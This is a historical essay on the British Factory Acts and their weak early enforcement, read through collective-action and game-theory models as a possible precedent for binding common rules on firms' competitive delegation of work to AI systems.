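# The British Factory Acts as a precedent for limiting competitive pressure to delegate to AI

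## Why one mill owner could not shorten the working day alone

The Factory Acts were British statutes, beginning in 1802, that regulated the ages, hours and conditions of work in factories. The early Acts covered textile mills, above all cotton, and by 1878 the Acts covered most of British manufacturing. They limited the hours of children, young persons under 18 and, from 1844, women. These groups are called protected persons. None of the Acts directly limited the hours of adult men.

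Many mill owners opposed the laws, arguing that competition forced them to keep long hours. An owner who stopped his machines at six while a rival ran until eight would lose trade to that rival. Competitive pressure is the loss a firm can expect if it gives up a profitable practice while its rivals keep it. The strength of this pressure on mill owners depended on the nature of the cotton business.

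### The mill as a business

The economist Nassau Senior, in *Letters on the Factory Act* (1837), put the workforce of a large mill at 700 to 1,400 people of all ages and both sexes, almost all on piece-work. Such a mill also tied up a great deal of money in equipment that earned nothing while it stood still. A manufacturer named Ashworth told Senior, in a remark that The Spectator printed in June 1837, that a labourer who lays down his spade idles eighteenpence worth of capital, whereas a hand who leaves the mill idles vastly more. A generation later another spinner gave *The Times* figures for his own mill, which Marx copied into his manuscript *Relative Surplus Value (continued)* (1863). The mill had 800 workers and cost him about £6,000 a year when it was not running, including £2,450 in rent, or about three shillings a week for every worker he was not employing.

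Senior tried to work out what an hour of the working day was worth. He supposed a mill with £100,000 invested, £80,000 of it in building and machinery and £20,000 in cotton and wages, which sold £115,000 of goods a year. The working day averaged eleven and a half hours, or 23 half-hours, so each half-hour brought in £5,000 of the year's sales. The first twenty half-hours replaced the capital, the next paid for wear, and the last two made up the whole net profit of £10,000. By this calculation, shortening the day by an hour would eliminate the profit. The Spectator reprinted the calculation in March 1844, the year of a major new Act.

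Senior's calculation describes an imaginary mill and treats longer and shorter days inconsistently. For a longer day of 13 hours he added some £2,600 to the outlay on cotton and wages, but for a shorter day he subtracted nothing, although a mill that stops earlier spins less cotton. Reducing the outlay in the same proportion leaves a profit of about £1,700. He also assumed that one year's sales must replace the entire £80,000 of building and machinery, and then charged for wear as well. His result is therefore no guide to real margins. But his assumption that prices stay the same is about right for an owner who shortens his day alone, because his mill is too small a part of the trade to move the price of yarn, and he bears the whole loss. If every mill shortens its day, less yarn comes to market and the price may rise to cover part of the loss.

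Even sending only the children home early was hard, because it threatened the output of the whole mill. One water wheel or steam engine commonly drove all the machines through shafts and belts, and the people working at them depended on one another. Senior, who opposed shorter hours, described most of the work as watching the machinery and piecing (rejoining) broken threads, and he thought it easy enough to make long hours practicable. Children did much of the piecing, and without them the adults could not keep up production. After 1833, according to the economic history *The Industrial Revolution*, masters tended to evade the limits on children because that was the most convenient way to keep up the men's customary hours. Karl Marx observed in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that once Parliament had limited the hours of women and young persons as well as children, the men's day in practice shrank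 to match, since most processes needed all of them together.

### The Acts in order

| Year | What the Act did |
|---|---|
| 1802 | Limited apprentices in textile mills to 12 hours a day and phased out their night work |
| 1819 | Barred children under 9 from cotton mills and limited those aged 9 to 16 to 12 hours |
| 1825 | Shortened Saturday to nine hours in cotton mills and stopped mill-owning magistrates from hearing cases |
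| 1831 | Extended the 12-hour limit in cotton mills to age 18 and banned night work under 21 |
| 1833 | Covered most textile mills, limited children under 13 to 8 hours, and created the factory inspectorate, salaried officials who could enter mills and enforce the law |
| 1844 | Brought women under the 12-hour limit and cut the children's day to 6½ hours, making them half-timers, who spent part of the day at school |
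| 1847 | Set a ten-hour day for women and young persons from May 1848 |
| 1850 | Fixed the hours between which women and young persons could work, to end relays, the shifts that kept a mill running longer than any one of them could lawfully work |
| 1853 | Put children within the same fixed hours |
| 1864 | Extended the Acts to potteries, match-making and a few other trades |
| 1867 | Extended them to most factories with 50 or more workers; a companion Act dealt with small workshops |
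| 1874 | Cut the textile week to 56½ hours for protected persons and raised the minimum age, in stages, to 10 |
| 1878 | Consolidated the earlier Acts in a single statute |

Any mill owner could have adopted these limits without waiting for Parliament, and a few did cut hours on their own. Two writers of the period explained why most would not.

### Mill and Marx on the missing agreement

The philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill supported legal limits on factory work in the *Examiner*, a London weekly, on 29 January 1832. A committee of flax-spinners in Dundee had published a paper asking for a law to limit young people's hours in the mills, and had said they would accept lower earnings in return. Mill wanted to go further and gradually close the factories to children under 14 and to women of any age. The standard objection was that individuals judge their own interests better than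 a government can. Mill agreed up to a point, but argued that in some cases everybody would gain if everybody acted in a certain way, yet it is in no individual's interest to do so "unless he has some security that all others will do so too".

Mill gave the example of working families agreeing to keep wives and young children out of the mills. With fewer workers available, wages would rise until the man alone earned what the whole family had earned before. But any family that then broke the agreement would get both the high wage and the extra earnings. The needy and the selfish would break it first. Wages would fall again, and eventually every family would have to send its children back to the mills to survive. Mill thought only a law could hold such an agreement together. He compared it to the law against theft, because when some people choose not to steal, stealing becomes more profitable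 for the rest.

This is a collective-action problem, in which all members of a group would gain from a common restraint but each gains more by breaking it. *The Classical Economists and the Factory Acts* (Blaug, 1958) quoted the passage, and *Class Agency under Conditions of Self-Enforcement* (Ertürk, 2019) took it from Blaug to introduce a problem among mill owners. Mill's article does not quite support that use, because the competitors in it are labouring families. Mill expected the whole loss of output to come out of the owners' profits, and he thought it mattered more that a labourer should live in comfort than that his employer should have £2,000 a year instead of £1,000.

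Mill returned to the point in Book V, chapter xi, of his *Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1848. He supposed that factory workers could earn as much in nine hours as in ten if nearly all of them stopped at nine. A man who refuses the tenth hour while others work it will either find no employer or lose a tenth of his pay. If nearly everyone stops at nine and the day's wage stays at, say, 36 pence, hourly pay rises from 3.6 pence to 4, and a man who still works ten hours earns 40 pence. The incentive to work the tenth hour therefore grows as more people give it up.

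Mill thought a few such people would do no harm, but he expected so many that the others would have to follow and would end up working the long day for the old wage. His argument depended on wages holding up and the goods keeping their markets, which he called "a question of fact, not of principle". He used the nine-hour law to illustrate what laws can do and did not recommend it. By then he had also changed his mind about women, and in the same chapter he argued against closing factory work to them even in part.

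In a passage of *Capital* that Ertürk quotes, Marx argued that the overwork of labourers does not depend on the good or ill will of the individual capitalist, because competition subjects him to "external coercive laws". He compared the owners to speculators in a stock swindle who all know that the crash will come and each hope it will land on a neighbour. Marx also reported that in the years before the Act of 1844, manufacturers who had obeyed the Act of 1833 repeatedly petitioned Parliament about unfair competition from those who broke it.

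### Two mills and four outcomes

Ertürk models the owners' position as a game between two mills. Each owner can comply with a limit on hours or defy it. An owner does best if he defies the limit while his rival complies, second best if both comply, third best if both defy, and worst if he alone complies. Ertürk gives only this ranking, and the figures below are invented to fit it. They can be read as profit in hundreds of pounds a year, with owner A's figure first in each cell.

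| | B complies | B defies |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| **A defies** | 10, 2 | 5, 5 |

If B complies, A earns 8 by complying and 10 by defying. If B defies, A earns 2 by complying and 5 by defying. A earns more by defying in both cases, and so does B, who faces the same figures. Both therefore defy and earn 5 each, though each would have earned 8 if both had complied. This can happen without greed or error on either side. A promise between the two owners would not prevent it, because each still gains by breaking his word if the other keeps his. The same reasoning applies with more mills. In Ertürk's version with many owners and no penalty, an owner who defies earns more however many of the others comply.

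A penalty with an expected cost above 3 makes complying the better choice whatever the rival does. The expected cost is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it, so if inspectors convict one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed 30. An expected cost between 2 and 3 makes complying the better choice only for an owner whose rival already complies. With many firms, the same effect produces a compliance threshold, the share of firms that must already obey a rule before obeying becomes the better choice for the next firm.

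### When the owners would rather not be bound

Suppose instead that two mills which both defy earn 9 each rather than 5. That could happen if overwork costs the owners little because the children and their families bear the damage and new hands are easy to find. Each owner still earns more by defying, whatever the other does. He gets 10 rather than 8 if the other complies, and 9 rather than 2 if the other defies. Each can still truthfully say that he cannot stop alone. But a law that made both comply would cut each owner's earnings from 9 to 8, so both would fight it.

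This second situation is harm to outsiders, in which competitors gain from a practice that harms people outside their group. In the mills it would look the same as a collective-action problem, since in both cases every mill runs long hours and every owner blames competition. The difference becomes visible only when someone proposes a common rule, a limit that binds every competitor in a market at the same time. Owners with a collective-action problem have reason to ask for such a rule, while owners who profit at the expense of outsiders have reason to resist it. In the second case, the people harmed, or others willing to act for them, have to demand the rule and overcome the owners' opposition.

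Differences between owners also make the test harder to interpret. Suppose each mill makes a profit of 5, and a rule would raise a large modern mill's profit to 7 and cut a small country mill's to 3. The large mill's owner will petition for the law and the small mill's owner against it, but the large owner's petition is no evidence that the trade as a whole would gain.

Historians disagree about which of these descriptions fits the mills. Ertürk (2020), in *Collective action, opportunism, and class agency under ineffective state enforcement*, reports that Douglass Booth argued in 1978 that the Acts solved a collective-action problem among the owners. In Booth's account, rapid growth was ruining the health of the workforce they all relied on, fewer new workers were arriving from the countryside, and no owner could gain by shortening the working day alone. Ertürk agrees, and describes the owners'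 position as a Prisoner's Dilemma, the game whose order of payoffs appears in the first table. Katherine Moos (2021), in *The political economy of state regulation*, also reads the Acts as the answer to a coordination problem, but among households as well as firms. She argues that the incentives of both led to overwork, which damaged the health of the working class, unsettled the existing order between men and women, and stirred the working and middle classes to political action. In an earlier working paper, Moos (2017) adds that the market could not correct itself because the wage bargain took no account of the unpaid work at home that kept the labour force alive. Her account is closer than Booth's to Mill's 1832 article, which describes competition between families.

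The opposing view is that large owners used the Acts to hurt smaller ones. Howard Marvel's *Factory Regulation* (1977) is its best-known statement. According to Ertürk's summary, Marvel and a later writer, P. Lawrence, treat the Acts as a cartel device, because a shorter day let the big cotton mills cut output and raise prices. Jane Takes On History's blog essay *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020) compares this to a well-known pattern in which people who profit from a restriction join people who want it on moral grounds. The essay finds the parallel credible but doubts that Marvel has proved his case.

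Ertürk, citing Marvel, notes that smaller, rural and technically backward producers resisted a shorter day most strongly. This fits the cartel reading, but it would also be true if every owner stood to gain in the long run and the backward ones faced the highest adjustment costs. The complaints of Marx's law-abiding petitioners are similarly ambiguous. These owners were complying while others defied the law, which is the worst outcome in the table. Either strict enforcement or repeal would have got them out of it, and their complaints about cheats do not by themselves show which they would have chosen.

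Booth's reading looks weakest for the 1830s. Marx relates that manufacturers campaigned against the Act of 1833 as it came into force, and in 1835 pushed the government into proposing that full protection for children should end at 12 instead of 13. Owners who wanted a common rule are unlikely to have spent those years trying to weaken the one they had. Ertürk concedes that plentiful labour hid the owners' shared problem for a long time, and during that time the payoffs were nearer to 9 than to 5. The mills probably began as a case of harm to outsiders and became more of a collective-action problem as fresh labour grew scarcer and more owners obeyed a law that their rivals broke.

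The same doubt applies to AI delegation, which means giving AI systems work or decisions that people used to handle. A firm that holds back may lose business to rivals that do not. The Factory Acts are a possible precedent because Parliament eventually bound competing mill owners, many of whom had said that none of them could shorten the working day alone. Whether the precedent carries over depends first on whether firms today would prefer a rule that binds them all, as in the first table, or no rule at all.

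## The Factory Act of 1833 and the unenforced laws before it

Before 1833 Parliament passed four main laws on work in the mills, in 1802, 1819, 1825 and 1831. Mill owners helped promote several of them, beginning with the first, but owners could break all four at little risk. Parliament left enforcement to justices of the peace, unpaid local magistrates who tried minor offences, and did not add salaried inspectors until 1833.

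### Peel and the parish apprentices

The Act of 1802 protected parish apprentices, pauper children whom the poor-law authorities bound to an employer for a term of years. Early cotton mills ran on water power, often in remote valleys where workers were scarce, so owners took on apprentices. In 1784 an infectious fever broke out at a cotton works in Radcliffe, near Manchester. The county magistrates asked local physicians to investigate, and the physicians blamed crowding, foul air and overwork for its spread. The magistrates resolved to refuse apprenticeships in mills where children had to work at night or for more than ten hours a day. In 1796 one of the physicians, Thomas Percival, proposed asking Parliament for a general law.

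Sir Robert Peel the elder, a rich cotton manufacturer and father of the later prime minister, sponsored the 1802 bill. According to *A History of Factory Legislation* (Hutchins and Harrison, 1911), he had found gross mismanagement in his own factories and, having no time to correct it himself, asked Parliament to do so. The bill met little opposition because members regarded it as an extension of the poor law. One member's proposal to cover everybody in every factory met the objection that a bill about educating apprentices could hardly apply to free workers who might leave within a week.

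The *Factory Act 1802* limited apprentices to 12 hours' work a day, not counting meals, between six in the morning and nine at night. It banned their night work from June 1803, but gave mills with 1,000 spindles or more up to another year to comply. Owners also had to teach apprentices during working hours for the first four years of their apprenticeship, give them a new suit of clothes every year and put no more than two in a bed.

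To enforce these rules, the justices of each county had to appoint two visitors each year, normally a magistrate and a clergyman, neither with any interest in a mill. The visitors could enter a mill at any time of day and had to report on it to the county court. An owner who wilfully broke the Act faced a fine of £2 to £5, half of it payable to the informer. The fine for obstructing a visitor was higher, at £5 to £10.

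Some magistrates took the job seriously. Hutchins and Harrison cite one who reported sixteen apprentices in a bedroom fit for eight, apparently without measuring it. In other districts nobody appears to have known that the Act existed. The larger problem was that the Act soon covered few of the children. Steam engines let owners build in towns, where they could hire "free" children who lived with their parents and whom the owners did not have to house or feed. A Bolton magistrate who had investigated 29 cotton mills told a House of Lords committee in 1819 that 20 of them employed 550 children under 14 and no apprentices. The other nine had 98 apprentices between them.

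### Owen's hours and Owen's bill

Robert Owen, who ran the cotton mill at New Lanark in Scotland, wanted a law for free children as well. He told Peel's parliamentary committee in 1816 that he had gradually cut the day in his own mill from 14 hours to 12, including an hour and a quarter for meals, which left 10¾ hours of work. He employed no children under ten, and said that employing them was "injurious to the children, and not beneficial to the proprietors" (quoted in *A History of Western Society*).

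Owen estimated that the shorter day cost him a fraction of a penny on each yard of cloth made from his yarn. He expected to recover the loss before the end of the year and to spin as cheaply in 10¾ hours as he had in 11¾, which meant raising output per hour by about 9 per cent. A sceptical committee member asked how shorter hours could affect a machine's output. Owen answered that his workers now watched the machines more closely, prevented breakages and lost less time at the start of the day, at meals and at closing.

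Owen gave these figures himself while campaigning for a bill. If they were right, other owners could have copied him and lost very little, yet few did. The economist W. H. Hutt, in *The Factory System of the Early Nineteenth Century* (1926), saw a contradiction in Hutchins and Harrison's claims that shorter hours raised productivity and that competition stopped owners from shortening them. Owen's evidence suggests how both could be true, since his loss came at once and output recovered month by month. A prosperous firm could carry the loss in the meantime, but many of the first mill owners had started as workers and had little capital. They may have been unable to wait for the recovery, or may not have believed it would come.

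Owen also tested whether his competitors would accept a law that bound them all. At a meeting he called in Glasgow, textile manufacturers enthusiastically supported his proposal to petition against the duties on cotton, but rejected his proposal to ask the government to shorten hours in all their mills.

Owen then took his case to London, and Peel introduced a bill in 1815. Owen's draft covered all textile mills with 20 or more workers, barred children under ten, limited everyone under 18 to 10½ hours a day and provided for paid inspectors. Peel moved slowly, which gave opponents time to organise. The 1819 Act covered only cotton mills. It barred children under nine, allowed those under 16 to work 12 hours a day, and left enforcement to magistrates.

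Committees of both Houses had meanwhile asked doctors whether long hours harmed children, but the answers did little to settle the question. Hutt notes that six of the nine doctors before Peel's committee admitted knowing mills only by hearsay. The doctors who appeared before the Lords in 1818 had seen children at work in mills, but refused to say how many hours were harmful. One of them, E. Hulme, argued that he could judge only by results, so if somebody stood for 23 hours without injury, he would have to call it consistent with health. Hutchins and Harrison suspected that mill owners had suborned one or two of these witnesses, whereas Hutt thought they were honestly refusing to speculate.

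### Why obedience was close to voluntary

The Act of 1819 did not provide for routine inspection. Magistrates could send someone into a mill only after two witnesses had sworn that its owner was breaking the law. In 1825 John Cam Hobhouse, the member of Parliament who sponsored the next two Acts, counted two prosecutions since the 1819 Act took effect in 1820. Suppose the Act covered only 100 mills, which is surely too few, and every conviction brought a £20 fine. Two prosecutions in five years would give each owner a 1 in 250 chance of facing a case in any year, and an expected fine of about 1s 7d a year for breaking the law.

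Hobhouse's Acts of 1825 and 1831 removed some obstacles to enforcement and created others. The 1825 Act barred magistrates from hearing cases if they, their fathers or their sons owned mills, and the 1831 Act barred owners' brothers too. If somebody proved that a mill's machinery had run at night, the owner had to show that he had employed nobody under age. But from 1825 a parent's word about a child's age freed the employer from responsibility. The time allowed for complaints also fell, from three months to two months and then to three weeks.

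Outsiders had no right to enter a mill, so most complaints had to come from the people who worked there. The fine had by now risen to between £10 and £20, and the informer's half was a large sum for a mill worker. But a worker who informed could expect to lose his job. Witnesses told Parliament in 1832 that nobody who informed or testified against a master could find work in a district where people knew his name.

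Many workers also had their own reasons to keep quiet. In 70 Lancashire mills, adult workers, not the mill owners, employed about half the workers under 18. A spinner who paid his own child piecers earned more when they stayed late. One witness explained that a spinner with three piecers could run an hour or more past the limit by sending them out one at a time while the other two did the work of three. The owner could then point to the children outside as proof that nobody had exceeded 12 hours.

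The same witness thought that nearly all the owners in Manchester obeyed the law, while owners eight or ten miles away openly broke it. Speakers at a meeting of clergy and gentry in Manchester in 1832 said that nobody would have observed the Act of 1831 if an association had not formed to prosecute offenders. The law therefore worked best where private citizens enforced it, and owners who obeyed had to compete with neighbours who did not.

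In 1831 the physician Turner Thackrah described how competition between mills had lengthened the working day. Mills had once allowed an hour for dinner. One large manufacturer, pressed by orders, asked his workers to come back five minutes early, and other mills soon did the same. Five minutes became ten, and then owners found that people could eat breakfast while they worked. Each change let a mill sell its goods slightly cheaper, so its rivals had to follow. Thackrah thought most owners were humane, but he believed that none could now let his workers leave earlier without loss, and that only a law could change this.

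### The campaign for ten hours

The Acts up to 1831 did not limit the hours of free children in Yorkshire's woollen and worsted mills. In September 1830 Richard Oastler, a Tory who had campaigned against slavery in the West Indies, stayed with John Wood, a large Yorkshire manufacturer who had been trying to improve conditions in the mills. Wood told him that the factory children lived worse than slaves. Oastler wrote a letter headed "Slavery in Yorkshire", which the *Leeds Mercury* printed in October. He described children aged seven to fourteen who worked from six in the morning until seven in the evening with a half-hour break. One of his opponents, Samuel Townend, conceded that the children worked these hours but argued that the work was far from laborious.

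Oastler's letters turned a scattered demand into a mass movement. Mill workers formed Short Time Committees, first in Yorkshire and then again in Lancashire, to press for a ten-hour day. A newspaper later called the committees a "strange combination of Socialists, Chartists and ultra Tories". The Chartists were radicals who wanted the vote for working men. On 24 April 1832 more than 12,000 people gathered at York to support a ten-hours bill, many after walking through two days of rain.

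In public the campaigners talked mainly about children. Politicians who would never vote to limit men's hours might still vote to protect children. But the workers also wanted a shorter day for themselves. A meeting in Leeds resolved that limiting children's hours would bring unemployed men into work. Others expected that adults would have to stop when the children did, because neither could run the mill without the other.

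Lancashire workers knew how easily owners evaded the law, and they wanted Parliament to stop the engines outside fixed hours. A meeting of master spinners in Manchester took the same view in 1832. They petitioned for any limit to be "equal and effectual in its operation", which meant restricting the power that drove the machines. But the two sides disagreed about the number of hours. Most owners wanted the existing 12-hour law to work. The workers said they would rather have an ineffective 10-hour law than an effective 12-hour one, because they expected Parliament to find ways to enforce a limit once it had set one.

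Michael Sadler, a Tory member of Parliament, introduced their bill in December 1831. It would have limited everybody under 18 to ten hours of work a day, and eight on Saturdays, and banned night work for anyone under 21. Its only means of enforcement was a time book. In March 1832 the House of Commons sent the bill to a select committee, a group of members who would hear evidence, which Sadler chaired. The bill never passed. Sadler stood for Leeds in the election at the end of the year, lost to the historian Thomas Macaulay, and left Parliament. The Short Time Committees sent a clergyman, G. S. Bull, to ask Lord Ashley, a young Tory aristocrat, to take Sadler's place. Ashley had read extracts from the select committee's evidence, and he agreed.

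### Two inquiries into the same mills

Sadler's committee published its evidence in August 1832, and its accounts of beaten, crippled and exhausted children caused an outcry. Mill owners demanded a second inquiry, to be held in the factory districts. The government appointed a Royal Commission, whose members included Edwin Chadwick and Southwood Smith, followers of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. The commission produced its first report in about two months.

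| | Sadler's committee, 1832 | Royal Commission, 1833 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted it | Members of Parliament unwilling to pass the bill without an inquiry | Mill owners answering Sadler |
| Who testified | Mill workers, doctors and campaigners, mostly of Sadler's choosing | Owners, doctors and those workers who ignored a boycott |
| Conditions | Before members of Parliament, not on oath | In the mill districts, in private, with oaths |
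| What it found | Long hours, cruelty, disease and deformity | Long hours, harm to health and schooling, but no general cruelty by owners |

Hutt attacked the first inquiry on several grounds. By agreement, Sadler called his witnesses first, but he published their evidence before his opponents could call theirs. His witnesses also described abuses from earlier years as though they were still happening. Only three of the witnesses came from Manchester, the centre of the cotton trade. One of these three repeated his story to the commission but would not swear to it, and the commissioners judged it "absolutely false". Hutt adds that Friedrich Engels, himself a critic of mill owners, called Sadler's report partisan.

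Harbor's *Why was legislation to improve factory conditions enacted between 1833 and 1850* compares what another witness, Joseph Hebergam, told the two inquiries. He told Sadler's committee that accidents at work were frequent, but softened this before the commission, explaining that he meant hurting his knuckles and could not recall seeing anything worse.

The second inquiry also had faults. The Short Time Committees regarded it as a delaying tactic and refused to give evidence, so a larger share of the evidence came from owners, with over 500 employers sending in testimony. Private hearings may have made it easier for frightened workers to talk, but they also prevented the public from checking what those workers said. A witness who expected to lose his livelihood for speaking against his employer had reason to retract his testimony, whether or not it was true.

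Hutt was not neutral either. He wrote to defend the early factory system and argued that rising wealth would have ended its evils without any law. He relied on the commission's finding that workers, not owners, inflicted most of the deliberate cruelty. That finding is believable, since so many workers employed the children themselves, but it does not make the harm to the children any smaller. His evidence on health is stronger. One commissioner, Cowell, measured and weighed factory children and found them as tall on average as other children and only slightly lighter. Weak children may have gone into cotton mills because the work was light, as some witnesses said, which would make the mills look worse in this comparison than they were. The mills would look better than they were if the sickest children had already left.

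Historians still use the commission's records. Minoletti (2011), in *The Importance of Ideology*, uses them to study men's and women's work and wages in the mills. Sadler's report is a poor guide to cruelty and deformity in the typical mill, because he picked the cases. The two inquiries were closer on hours. The commission put the usual working day at between 11 and 12 hours. It concluded that children commonly worked as long as adults, and that in many cases this damaged their health and deprived them of some or all of their schooling. It described the existing law as "almost entirely inoperative". The commission's findings carried particular weight with Parliament because it found a case for legislation even though the mill owners had asked for the inquiry.

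### Shorter hours for children, none for men

The commissioners nevertheless rejected the ten-hours bill. They objected that it would in practice have shortened the working day for grown men, whom they considered able to bargain for themselves. They thought children could not do so, and that ten hours was still too long for a nine-year-old.

The commission proposed separating the children's working day from the adults'. Younger children would work about eight hours, and an owner who wanted to run the factory longer could employ two sets of children, one after the other. The Short Time Committees had expected a limit on children's hours to shorten the adults' day too. They saw at once that two sets of children working eight hours each would let an owner keep the adults at work for sixteen.

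Manufacturers proposed appointing inspectors. They told the commissioners that only officials with regular access to the mills could enforce rules that neither masters nor workers had an immediate interest in obeying. The commissioners noted that most of these manufacturers wanted other mills restricted to the hours their own mills already worked. The manufacturers asked for resident local officials, but the commissioners thought these too expensive and recommended travelling inspectors instead.

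Lord Althorp, a leading minister, put the main recommendations into a government bill, and Ashley had to give up his own, which relied on heavier punishment, with prison for a third offence. Heavier penalties would have done little while workers were afraid to complain. But the campaigners had no faith in the inspectors proposed by the government and expected the mill owners to control them. At least 100,000 people protested against the government's plan on a moor near Bradford on 1 July 1833. Parliament passed the bill in August.

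### What the Act of 1833 required

The *Factories Act 1833* applied to cotton, woollen, worsted, linen, silk and similar mills that used steam, water or other mechanical power. It exempted lace-making. Its limits depended on age:

| Age | Longest day | Longest week | Night work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 9 | No work, except in silk mills | None | None |
| 9 to 12 | 9 hours, or 10 in silk mills | 48 hours | Barred |
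| 13 to 17 | 12 hours | 69 hours | Barred |
| 18 and over | No limit | No limit | Allowed |

Many summaries misstate the daily limit for the youngest group, which was nine hours. UK Parliament, for example, gives eight. The mistake probably comes from section 8, where the heading gives eight hours but the clause beneath it gives nine. Another transcription, the *Labour of Children, etc., in Factories Act 1833*, has the same mismatch. Eight hours is the daily average when the weekly limit of 48 hours is spread over six days, but an owner could lawfully work a child nine hours a day from Monday to Friday and three on Saturday.

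The children's limit applied to those under 11 six months after the Act passed, to those under 12 a year later, and to those under 13 a year after that. Every child under this limit had to attend school for at least two hours a day, six days a week, and bring the employer a teacher's voucher each Monday. An inspector could order the employer to deduct up to a penny in every shilling of the child's wages to pay for the schooling. Since Britain had no general register of births to prove a child's age, a surgeon or physician had to certify that the child had the "ordinary Strength and Appearance" of a nine-year-old.

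According to the Act, the earlier laws had failed partly because they lacked proper officers to enforce them. The Act gave the king power to appoint four inspectors, who could enter any mill while it was running, question anybody there, make binding rules and try offenders themselves. An owner who broke the law faced a fine of £1 to £20, which the inspector or magistrate could reduce or drop if the offence was neither wilful nor grossly negligent. Parents who profited from a child's illegal work could be fined 20 shillings. Workers and agents who broke the rules without the owner's knowledge could also be fined, so the law now covered a spinner who kept his own piecers late. The inspectors' powers were new, but it was still uncertain how well four men could use them across the whole country.

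### Did steam mills gain at the expense of water mills?

Marvel argued in 1977 that large steam-powered mills gained from the Act because it cost their water-powered rivals more. A rule that raises a firm's costs can still raise its profits if it drives up the price by more. Suppose, in invented figures, that steam and water mills both spin a pound of yarn for 10d and sell it for 11d. The Act adds ¼d to the steam mill's cost and 1½d to the water mill's. Water mills now need at least 11½d a pound to break even, so they cut output until the price reaches that level. The steam mill's margin rises from 1d to 1¼d.

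This works only if the loss of water-powered output raises the price enough. If other steam mills quickly fill the gap and the price rises to only 11⅛d, the steam mill earns ⅞d and is worse off than before. The argument therefore requires that the Act cost water mills considerably more than it cost steam mills, and that water mills supplied enough of the market for their lost output to affect the price.

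The first condition is plausible. Records from individual mills and districts suggest that children's share of the workforce was one and a half to three times as large in water-powered mills as in steam-powered ones. A rural owner would also have struggled to find a second set of children, while an owner in Manchester could hire them nearby. Water mills also needed to work long hours when they could, because streams ran low or flooded. Woollen manufacturers told Parliament in 1831 that fixed hours would ruin water-powered mills for this reason. As for the second condition, it was still unclear in 1833 whether steam or water would prevail, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, and many people considered water power cheaper.

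Large owners also wanted their smaller rivals restrained. Hobhouse told the Commons in 1831 that leading manufacturers supported his bill because mills that obeyed the law could not compete with small factories that worked through the night. The manufacturers who asked for inspectors two years later had a similar motive. This evidence fits Marvel's argument, but an owner who already obeys a law may want it enforced without hoping to put anybody out of business.

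Several concessions to water mills count against Marvel's view that steam owners designed the Act to hurt them. Section 3 let a water mill make up time lost to low or high water by working three extra hours a week. Section 5 let it move work into hours when other mills had to release their young workers, though nobody could work a longer day as a result, and children under 13 still had to stop at nine in the evening. These concessions reduced the water mills' disadvantage but did not remove it, because they did not reduce the cost of employing a second set of children.

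The decline of water power after 1833 does not prove that the Act hastened it either, because *The Industrial Revolution* describes small mills and water mills as already dying out in competition by the time of the commission. Hutt believed that the Act pushed work towards workshops and smaller factories, where employers could more easily evade it. If he was right, a law that was supposed to favour large mills favoured small ones instead. His evidence concerns the size of factories, however, and a small mill might run on steam, so it does not show whether the Act helped or harmed water power.

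Marvel's argument also does not easily explain where the pressure for a law came from. Oastler, Sadler and the Short Time Committees had forced the issue on a reluctant government, and Poulett Thompson, the minister who helped carry the Act, called it "an evil forced upon the Government". Large owners influenced the Act's form, above all its use of inspectors, but had much less to do with Parliament's decision to legislate.

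In March 1836, after a campaign by the owners, Thompson introduced a bill to end the children's limit at 12 instead of 13. Marvel's defenders could reply that these owners were the ones who had lost by the Act, but if the most powerful firms in the trade had profited from the children's limit, the trade should have defended it. Instead, the defence came from the mill workers, who had ridiculed the Act three years earlier. In Manchester alone, 33,000 of them signed a petition against weakening it. The government won the vote on 9 May by a majority of two, and Thompson withdrew the bill.

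## Enforcement from 1833 to 1853: inspectors, magistrates and shift systems

The four inspectors started work late in 1833. A commonly quoted estimate is that the Act covered about 4,000 mills, or a thousand for each inspector. An inspector who visited three mills every working day would have needed more than a year to visit all of his. He also had to bring prosecutions, write regular reports to the government and meet the other three inspectors in London twice a year.

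### The inspectors and their deputies

Campaigners for the ten-hour day expected little from the four inspectors. A member of the Short Time Committee at Birstall in Yorkshire dismissed three of them as "a briefless lawyer", "a broken down merchant" and "a poor aristocrat" (Cawood 2020, *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration*). The fourth, Leonard Horner, was a geologist and the son of an Edinburgh linen merchant, and owed his post to Lord Brougham, the Lord Chancellor. He began in Scotland, Ireland and the far north of England, moved to Lancashire within about three years, and stayed in the service until 1859.

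Each inspector earned £1,000 a year and at first paid his own travelling expenses out of it. Inspectors on their rounds often stayed and dined with mill owners and borrowed their carriages, and many workers concluded that the inspectors were on the owners' side.

The inspectors' deputies, called superintendents, made many of the visits but had no right of entry until 1844. Horner had five of them by December 1836. A crowd near Oldham mobbed one, Charles Trimmer, who later appeared to be pocketing fines. Another, Daniel Webster, took money from mill owners. In August 1837 Horner told his superintendents never to accept any part of a fine, although the earlier Acts had offered informers half of it as an incentive.

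Inspectors found it difficult to surprise factory owners. Horner reported in January 1839 that news of an inspector's arrival spread quickly and that owners who were breaking the law then did all they could to hide it.

### Proving a child's age

Inspectors had no good way to check a child's age. Some parents did not know how old their children were, and others exaggerated their children's ages because an older child could work longer and earn more. England began compulsory registration of births only in 1837, too late for children already in the mills. Families offered baptismal certificates, which were poor evidence of age, and obviously altered scraps of family Bibles. The inspectors refused such papers and relied on the surgeons' certificates that the Act required.

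Hutchins and Harrison report that cow-doctors and dentists signed certificates, and that many qualified surgeons, who depended on mill owners and workers for their practice, were generous in judging a child's strength. Robert Rickards, the first inspector for Manchester, therefore accepted certificates only from surgeons he had chosen. Lord Melbourne, the Home Secretary, at first refused to approve this, but the government later gave way and the other inspectors adopted the system.

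Cheating then took another form, in which an older, stronger child got a certificate from the surgeon and a younger one used it to work in the mill. One boy in Glasgow visited doctor after doctor and sold his certificates for a shilling or two each. The Manchester inspector advised his surgeons to keep duplicates of the certificates and compare them with the children they found at work.

### Magistrates and small fines

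The inspectors could try offenders themselves, but they found it awkward to act as both investigator and judge. They could instead take cases to the local magistrates, who were often mill owners or friends of mill owners.

In June 1837 Horner tested the Lancashire magistrates by prosecuting a prominent firm, the Ashworths of Bolton, for several offences, including employing children without certificates. The Ashworths had a reputation as good employers, and Henry Ashworth belonged to the same statistical society as Horner. The owners sat in court alongside the four magistrates, who dismissed three charges on technical grounds and convicted on three. The magistrates imposed the minimum fine of £1 for each conviction, plus 51 shillings in costs. Cawood points out that a firm could save money by paying such fines and continuing to employ the children.

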